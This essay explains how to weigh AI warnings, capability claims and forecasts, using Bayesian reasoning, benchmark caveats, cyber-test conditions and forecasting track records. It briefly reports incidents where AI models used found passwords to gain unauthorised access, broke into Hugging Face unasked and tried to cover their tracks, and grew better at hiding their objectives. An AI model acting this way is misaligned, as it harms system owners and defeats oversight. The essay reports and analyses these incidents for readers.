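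On 30 November Amodei announced, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This small benefit to the world doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, because the test of sincerity is how much Anthropic stands to lose, which could be substantial if a rival gets ahead in those six weeks. The timing weakens the evidence of sincerity somewhat, because Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which it sold them.

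According to Nolan, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a principle. The dispute was not about extinction, though, so it offers little evidence on that subject.

The share filing is a different kind of evidence, because shareholders can sue over it. *The State of AI* pointed out that Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign it. Still, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of the risk section is not a good guide either. In the comparison Mills published, the next longest after Anthropic's, at 50,400 words, belongs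 to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker.

Specific disclosures deserve more weight than general ones. The statement that AI could pose existential risks would be hard to prove false. But Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to gain administrator access and had reached someone's personal information. A court could examine those facts. It could also examine Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which a reader should count as reassuring. Nolan reports another admission, which has little marketing value. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

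None of this put investors off. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and its shares then rose 17%, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). This success doesn't settle whether warnings help sales, whatever the motive for them, because nobody knows how the company would have fared without them, and investors also had its revenue to consider. Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that they help. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, where companies are openly selling, and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.

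The claim that the warnings are only marketing does not fit the record well. Many of the people who give them seem to be afraid, though some also work for companies that benefit from sounding important. Ball, who finds the warnings foolish, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. Even if they were, they may be mistaken.

### How far one warning should move a reader

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An expert then warns about it, and the reader judges that the expert would be twice as likely to do so if the danger were real as if it were not.

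In 1,000 situations like this, the danger would be real in 100 and absent in 900. If the expert warns in 60% of the real cases and 30% of the others, the expert will give 60 true warnings and 270 false ones. The chance that a given warning is true is 60 out of 330, or about 18%. A shortcut is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which here is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and doubling gives 2 to 9, or 2 chances in 11.

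The reader should be more worried but still think the danger is probably not real. If an expert is twice as likely to offer reassurance when there is no danger, that reassurance lowers a 10% estimate to about 5%. If a speaker would say the same thing whether or not the danger is real, perhaps because an employer requires it, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

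A second warning that is just as informative and fully independent doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9, and raises the estimate to 31%, but few second warnings meet both conditions. The second speaker may be a colleague of the first who has seen the same test results. After the first warning, the reader expects the colleague to agree 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't, because a misleading test would mislead both speakers. The likelihood ratio is then 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, and the estimate rises only from 18% to 20%. A third colleague with the same evidence would add even less.

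Goldman proved the general point that a second person's agreement adds no evidence unless that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This holds even if the second person agrees only 40% of the time. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people in one field have very often learned from the same third person, so independence is a poor default.

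For this reason, support from Hubinger and Joe Benton, who also worked at Anthropic, adds little to the case that Coxon's warning is correct. Sceptics who repeat one another's arguments likewise add little to their own case. An evaluator who ran different tests, or a researcher at a rival company who found the same behaviour in a different model, would add far more than another colleague.

Even the first warning may be weaker evidence than it seems. Thousands of people work on AI, and some of them would probably predict disaster whether or not one was coming. Social media then spreads the most dramatic prediction. The reader should therefore ask how likely it was that somebody would give such a warning, not just how likely this person was to give it.

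### A checklist for neglected warnings

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both served on the US National Security Council, wrote *Warnings* (2017) about disasters that an expert had predicted and officials had failed to prevent, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call such experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

From these cases they drew up a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors. The Washington Times (2017) lists its four parts: the warning, the decision-makers who must react, the person giving the warning, and the critics who reject it. Users score each factor as high, medium, low or absent, as IBM explains. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, gives examples:

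- nothing like the predicted event has happened before
- nobody in particular is responsible for dealing with it
- decision-makers have too many other things to worry about, or lack the expertise to follow the data
- the person who gives the warning is unpleasant to deal with.

Warnings about AI would score highly on several of these factors, and Clarke and Eddy included AI among their possible future disasters, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Cassandra. But they told The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they had developed the template from their past cases. The warnings in those cases had come true, so the factors describe why people ignored correct warnings. People ignore incorrect warnings for many of the same reasons, and a crank can also be unpleasant and predict something unprecedented. A high score is therefore hard to interpret until somebody counts how often ignored false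 warnings have these features too.

Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, tried the checklist on other cases. It would have given fairly low priority to the correct warnings that Bernard Madoff was running an investment fraud. For most of the other warnings the reviewer considered, it produced "a firm 'maybe'". The reviewer was also unimpressed by the book's example of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, because thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about one company or another. The book gives little attention to failed warnings, such as the predictions of mass famine in the 1970s.

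In a talk covered by MIT News, Clarke said that people with a real warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. A non-specialist can check whether a speaker has done this, which could help separate true warnings from false ones. By this standard, readers would give more weight to an AI researcher who publishes test results and invites others to repeat the test than to one who offers only a number. They would also give more weight to a sceptic who names the result that would change their mind.

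Clarke and Eddy wrote their checklist to find experts whose warnings were being ignored, so it is less useful now that warnings about AI get attention.

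## Checking a claim about what AI can do

A speaker's knowledge and interests only help readers decide how far to trust that speaker. Readers can often check a capability claim more directly, because it describes something an AI system has already done. Seven questions cover most of what they need to find out.

1. What was the task? "Hacked a company" might refer to a real company, a simulated one or a single program.
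2. Under what conditions? This includes the exact model, its tools and instructions, its budget, and any help from people.
3. How often did it succeed, and does the report count every attempt?
4. What did it cost, in money and time?
5. Compared with whom? An older model, a member of the public and a specialist set very different standards.
6. Who ran the test, and who marked the answers?
7. Does the result carry over to real use?

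The order matters because a success rate means little until the reader knows what counted as success and how much help the model had. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists similar items for policymakers and other non-specialists. It adds that if an AI marks the answers, that AI should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output.

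### Why a score is an inference

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. The score records how a model did on those tasks on one occasion. Anyone who concludes that the model is "good at reasoning" also assumes that the tasks require reasoning and that the model would do as well on similar ones. Jo and Wilson (2026) complain in *Position* that evaluators rarely state such assumptions. They mention programs that detect a rare disease, for which accuracy is often misleading. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that labels every patient "healthy" is 99% accurate but never detects the disease.

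According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all AI benchmarks rely on the simplest theory of testing:

score = ability + random error

Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, so a longer test gives a better estimate. This works fairly well for people. But an AI model's answers can also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings or the surrounding text, which gives a longer formula:

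score = ability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Asking more questions in the same way won't remove the effects of the test's settings and context, because these are the same for every question. Testers have to vary them to find out how large the effects are.

The meaning of "ability" depends on the theory used to measure it. Many standardised exams use item response theory, which accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Under this theory, two models that both answer 80% of the questions correctly can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions.

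### When the questions leak

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may repeat an answer instead of working it out. Organisers therefore keep some questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest based on visual puzzles, describes a semi-private set of questions and a fully private one. The organisers report record scores only on those two sets. Questions are harder to keep secret when testing a commercial model, because they have to be sent to its developer's computers.

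Another way to look for leaks is to replace old questions with new ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Leaked answers could explain the gap, but so could harder questions. If human specialists found both versions equally difficult, a leak would be the more likely explanation. Either way, the 100% score doesn't mean that the model can exploit any flaw it meets.

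### One success and reliable performance

Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out how a finished program operates. A model that succeeds on only 70% of single attempts could get the same score. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.8%, so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. The chance that all four succeed is 24%.

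Whether it matters more that an AI can succeed at all or how often it succeeds depends on the use. A burglar who can try a lock repeatedly without being noticed needs to succeed only once, while a hospital that uses AI to calculate doses needs it to be right nearly every time. Some evaluators report both measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once, and that its average success rate on a different set of longer scenarios was 59%.

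Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack with 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and one mistake ended the attempt, the early version would have succeeded at about 96.3% of individual steps and the later one at 98.4%. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can often recover from mistakes, but it shows how a gain of about two percentage points per step can double the success rate for the whole task.

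### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

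The same model got both scores, but with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one request to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With only its notes to work from, the model probably plays worse, as a person would.

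ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. These were the best results from six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. All six scores were above 96% with the adapted harness, but they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one, where the model did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. A reader who sees only the best score would not know how much it depended on the settings.

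The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapted score is a better guide to what customers can get if they use the same features. ARC Prize made the adapted harness a regular part of its reporting only after it tested GPT-6 Astra, so the fairest measure of progress since March is the rise from under 1% to 70.3%, which is still very large for eight months.

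For the human comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and counted their actions. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, which makes it a harder standard than the average of everyone who tried. People received about $13 per game attempted, while the best adapted run cost about $19,000 for the whole set, so comparing the two requires dividing the second figure by the number of games.

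The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which designed the test, called the result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI. The test consists of games with fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. A score this high also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement, so ARC Prize is considering what a new test should cover.

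### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. An accurate summary has to include the test conditions, because a headline without them makes the test sound more alarming than it was. Such a summary could read, "A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. No security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start." Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists these conditions near the top.

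The task was still difficult. The AI Security Institute spent five months building the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier tests, this one had no deliberate weak point for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

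The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is still very cheap. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. For GPT-6 Astra, Constantin reports success in all 11 runs "that finished". A reader should ask why any other runs did not finish, because a model getting stuck would be evidence against its reliability in a way that a computer crash would not.

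The lack of defenders and the extra access made the task easier than a real attack on a similar network. Because the safeguards were disabled, a member of the public may not get the same help from the released model. The result still matters, because a determined attacker might get round the safeguards and could afford to spend far more than $168.

Evidence from outside the test helps with the last of the seven questions. Criminals were already using AI tools weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited new kinds of weakness. Attackers were using known methods faster and more cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra may be able to do more, but those attacks don't show whether it can succeed against a company that is watching its network.

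### A discovery that outsiders cannot inspect

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and told the public that there was no immediate threat. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

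The secrecy is reasonable because publishing the details could help attackers, but it means readers can't answer most of the seven questions. They can't tell whether a model found a weakness alone or specialists did most of the work with its help. They also can't tell how many attempts failed or what the successful ones cost.

Government agencies had confirmed part of the story before the companies spoke. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

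| Question | What the agencies confirmed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the discovery real? | Whitehouse called it new and valid | Whether British experts repeated the work themselves |
| What does it affect? | Methods in use now | Which methods |
| Is it dangerous? | No immediate and widespread threat | What an attack would require, and when it might become practical |
| Who found it? | AI companies disclosed it | How much of the work the models did |

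The confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because these agencies employ cryptographers and aren't selling AI. It is not fully independent, since Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner. It also provides very little evidence about what the models can do without expert help, which is the claim many readers will take from the story.

Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, noted that the US government saw no immediate threat while its National Security Agency (NSA) appeared to disagree. But the NSA's call to "immediately accelerate" the move to newer cryptography was for operators of the most sensitive government networks. Long-lived secrets need better protection before an attack becomes practical, because an enemy can copy encrypted messages today and read them years later if the encryption fails.

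New information can rule out some explanations without showing which of the others is right. On 3 December Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* (2026). Somebody might have found an attack that works on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for a future quantum computer, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. Postlethwaite said that there was no public evidence favouring any of them. Two days later the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. That makes the third explanation unlikely, but either of the other two could still be right.

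### Proofs that a computer can check

Anyone can confirm some mathematical results without trusting whoever produced them, even if that is a company with a financial interest in the claim. In a proof assistant such as Lean, somebody first writes the theorem in a precise formal language. A person or an AI then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Anyone can download the file and run the check again.

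Proof-checking software can confirm proofs that human reviewers struggle to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that, after several years, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales and colleagues then wrote a formal version, which the software confirmed in 2014.

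Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal theorem matches the claim in the headline, because a correct proof of an easier theorem would also pass. The check also doesn't verify how an AI found the proof, so a company that announces a machine-checked proof should explain how much people helped, how many other problems the model failed to solve, and what the work cost.

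Some cryptographic weaknesses would allow a similar demonstration. Certain methods are secure only because nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. A company that had learned to do this could publish the factors of a number nobody else had factored, and anyone could check them by multiplying. This would reveal which method was weak, but not how to attack it. The approach would not work for a weakness that is too expensive to exploit in practice. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton told the Science Media Centre that the December discoveries are currently understood to be of this kind.

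### Claims that AI cannot do something

The seven questions apply equally to claims that AI can't do something. A failure shows only that the system did not do the task on that occasion, with those tools and instructions, while a genuine success shows that it can do the task at least sometimes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra also found that the harness made a large difference. It was therefore a mistake to conclude from the low official scores that GPT-5.6 Sol could not learn such games.

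Developers shouldn't blame the set-up for every failure, because then no test could count against their claims. If they say a model would succeed under better conditions, they should specify those conditions and let somebody else run the test.

Claims about what AI can't do also go out of date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), finished on 30 November 2025, discussed two works that predicted disaster from superintelligence. It argued that none of the developments such a disaster requires had been observed. A year later, only some of those developments remain unobserved.

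| Statement of absence, November 2025 | Evidence from 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI has improved itself in a sustained, open-ended and autonomous way | AI helps to build its successors, according to Amodei, but he did not describe a process without people | Not refuted as worded, but AI now does part of the work |
| Progress shows no inflection point | Standard ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months; ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" | No longer safe to repeat |
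| No strategic misalignment | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unasked and tried to cover their tracks | Out of date |
| No lethal misalignment | The known break-ins killed nobody | Still holds |

The Hugging Face case was one of several. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so these cases are better evidence of poor control than of exceptional skill.

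Some of the paper's evidence was weak even when it was new. El Louadi presents a smooth line of progress from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that no sudden acceleration had occurred. But the paper explains that El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power, not from measured performance. The formula assumes steady improvement, so the line would have been smooth however the models had performed.

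El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains will always shrink as models approach the top. A model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points, however much it improves.

The paper concludes that sixty years without runaway self-improvement should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Whether it should depends on when believers expected runaway improvement to begin. For most of those years computers could not write a useful program, so believers and sceptics alike would have predicted no runaway improvement. Its absence in that period is therefore little evidence for either side (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Its absence is stronger evidence if AI systems can do much of the research and improvement still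 doesn't speed up.

Such a statement can become unreliable within a few months. On 22 September 2026 Martin wrote that no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the surge in software fixes had yet been observed. By 24 November Martin was reporting that the NCSC had announced a marked rise since September. The first report may have been correct when it appeared, but quoting it in December without the date would have misled people.

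A useful claim that AI has not done something names the model and the test. For example, Irregular reported that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra had solved any of the "Elite" challenges in its FrontierCyber test. Readers know exactly what the models failed to do, and testers can give a later model the same challenges.

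## Checking a forecast

Readers can check what an AI system has already done, but they have to wait to see whether a forecast comes true. In the meantime, the best evidence is usually how the same person's earlier forecasts turned out. Readers can judge that record only if the forecasts included a date, a criterion that people on both sides would accept, and a probability. For example, "An AI company will report yearly revenue above $200 billion by the end of 2027, 60% likely" includes all three.

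Many forecasters leave out the probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the work, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The attack never came, so a forecast of 20% would have scored much better than one of 80%, but nobody could score "serious possibility". Nobody can score "AI could end humanity within years" or "progress may well stall" either, because neither gives a probability.

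### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 different events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them should happen. A reader can learn little about calibration from a single event, because a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance also gave a 30% chance that it wouldn't happen.

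Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell the wet days from the dry ones. For each question, you subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

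The table scores two invented forecasters on five invented questions.

| Question | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Happened? | Bold penalty | Cautious penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a mathematics prize | 95% | 30% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| A certain country bans chatbots | 90% | 10% | No | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| A certain bank replaces half its staff | 80% | 10% | No | 0.64 | 0.01 |
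| An AI-written novel tops a bestseller list | 90% | 20% | No | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| A certain lab releases a new model | 95% | 90% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.45** | **0.11** |

The bold forecaster was confident about three things that never happened, and would have scored better by answering "50%" every time. Journalists would probably still introduce this person as the one who predicted the mathematics prize, which the cautious forecaster did not expect.

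Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get a worse score under this rule. If someone gives events a 70% chance and 70% of them happen, their score will average 0.21. Saying 100% every time would raise the average to 0.30.

Five questions are too few to judge a forecaster by. If the chatbot ban and the bestseller had happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.13 and the cautious one 0.39. Scores are also comparable only when people answered the same questions, since some questions are easier to forecast than others.

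### What Philip Tetlock found

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about the cold war (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He then collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

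Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", made less accurate forecasts than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Experts who appeared more often in the media also tended to be less accurate. In the AI debate, someone who explains every development by saying "bigger models always get better" or "these systems only imitate" looks like a hedgehog.

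From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a contest funded by a US intelligence research agency. They called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Most of these people stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain. They tended to have certain habits:

- They started from a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a relevant class of past cases, and then adjusted it for the case at hand.
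- They broke a large question into smaller ones.
- They gave precise probabilities and revised them often, usually by small amounts.
- They looked for reasons why they might be wrong, and kept score.

The first habit is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which past cases are relevant. Sceptics can point to the many failed predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s and conclude that the next one will probably fail too. Their opponents can cite recent forecasts of AI test scores, most of which were too low. A reader can ask which cases a forecaster counted and why.

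Most of the project's questions resolved within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome for four of the resolved questions about AI.

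| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. A cautious forecast can score as badly as a bold one. On a yes-or-no question, giving a 2.3% chance to something that then happens earns a penalty of 0.95, close to the worst possible.

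The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

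Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

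Todd includes his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them. When more than a thousand AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median estimate was about 2054.

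Todd has a stake in this conclusion. He writes a newsletter about the subject, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. He says that his early figures weren't formal forecasts and that some of the later ones were rushed. His 2026 revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. He also points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

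AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions. It had settled five by August, and four were wrong because progress was slower than predicted. These four included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

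These two records differ mainly because of how the forecasts were chosen. The tracker logs "the loudest public predictions", while many of the forecasts Todd scored came from panels whose members all answered the same questions. Bold predictions get attention, so a list of famous ones will contain many that overestimated the pace of progress. A striking forecast in the news is probably less reliable than a panel's median, but panel medians have recently underestimated that pace.

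Even on the same subject, some forecasts can be too low and others too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. But OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections in October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

### The "AI 2027" scenario

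The best-known recent forecast of disaster is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. It has two endings, one with a slowdown and one in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", so readers can check much of the forecast.

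The title misled some people about the forecast. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought the event was more likely than not to come later. Both can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen then.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, changes they had expected to take a year take about 18 months. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. They also admitted that a graph they had published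 contained an error. Progress on long programming tasks matched the forecast they had meant to show, but was only 66% of the pace the graph showed.

People grading their own forecasts can choose a flattering method. These two forecasters averaged their results by category and reported 65%, although averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. Their figure is more credible because it is the lower of the two, and it roughly matches an outsider's estimate. Johannes Haus, a consultant, divided the scenario into 66 testable statements and until recently put progress at about 70% of the predicted pace, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

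The scenario did worse on politics and society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete, although the scenario predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* has a similar record. He foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they work, but wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks.

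Critics also attacked the calculation behind the dates. In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique's main target was a curve on which AI progress keeps speeding up, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises the critique but defends the use of imperfect models.

The curve shows the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Suppose this length doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, so the curve reaches infinity at that point. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the same thing happens after ten years. A small change in an assumption that nobody can measure well therefore moves the date by five years. In their reply to the critique, the people who wrote the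 scenario admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the objections. By August 2026, however, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed disagreement about this curve among the method's "huge weaknesses" and added others.

The team has changed its forecast several times. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November the team went further, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers.

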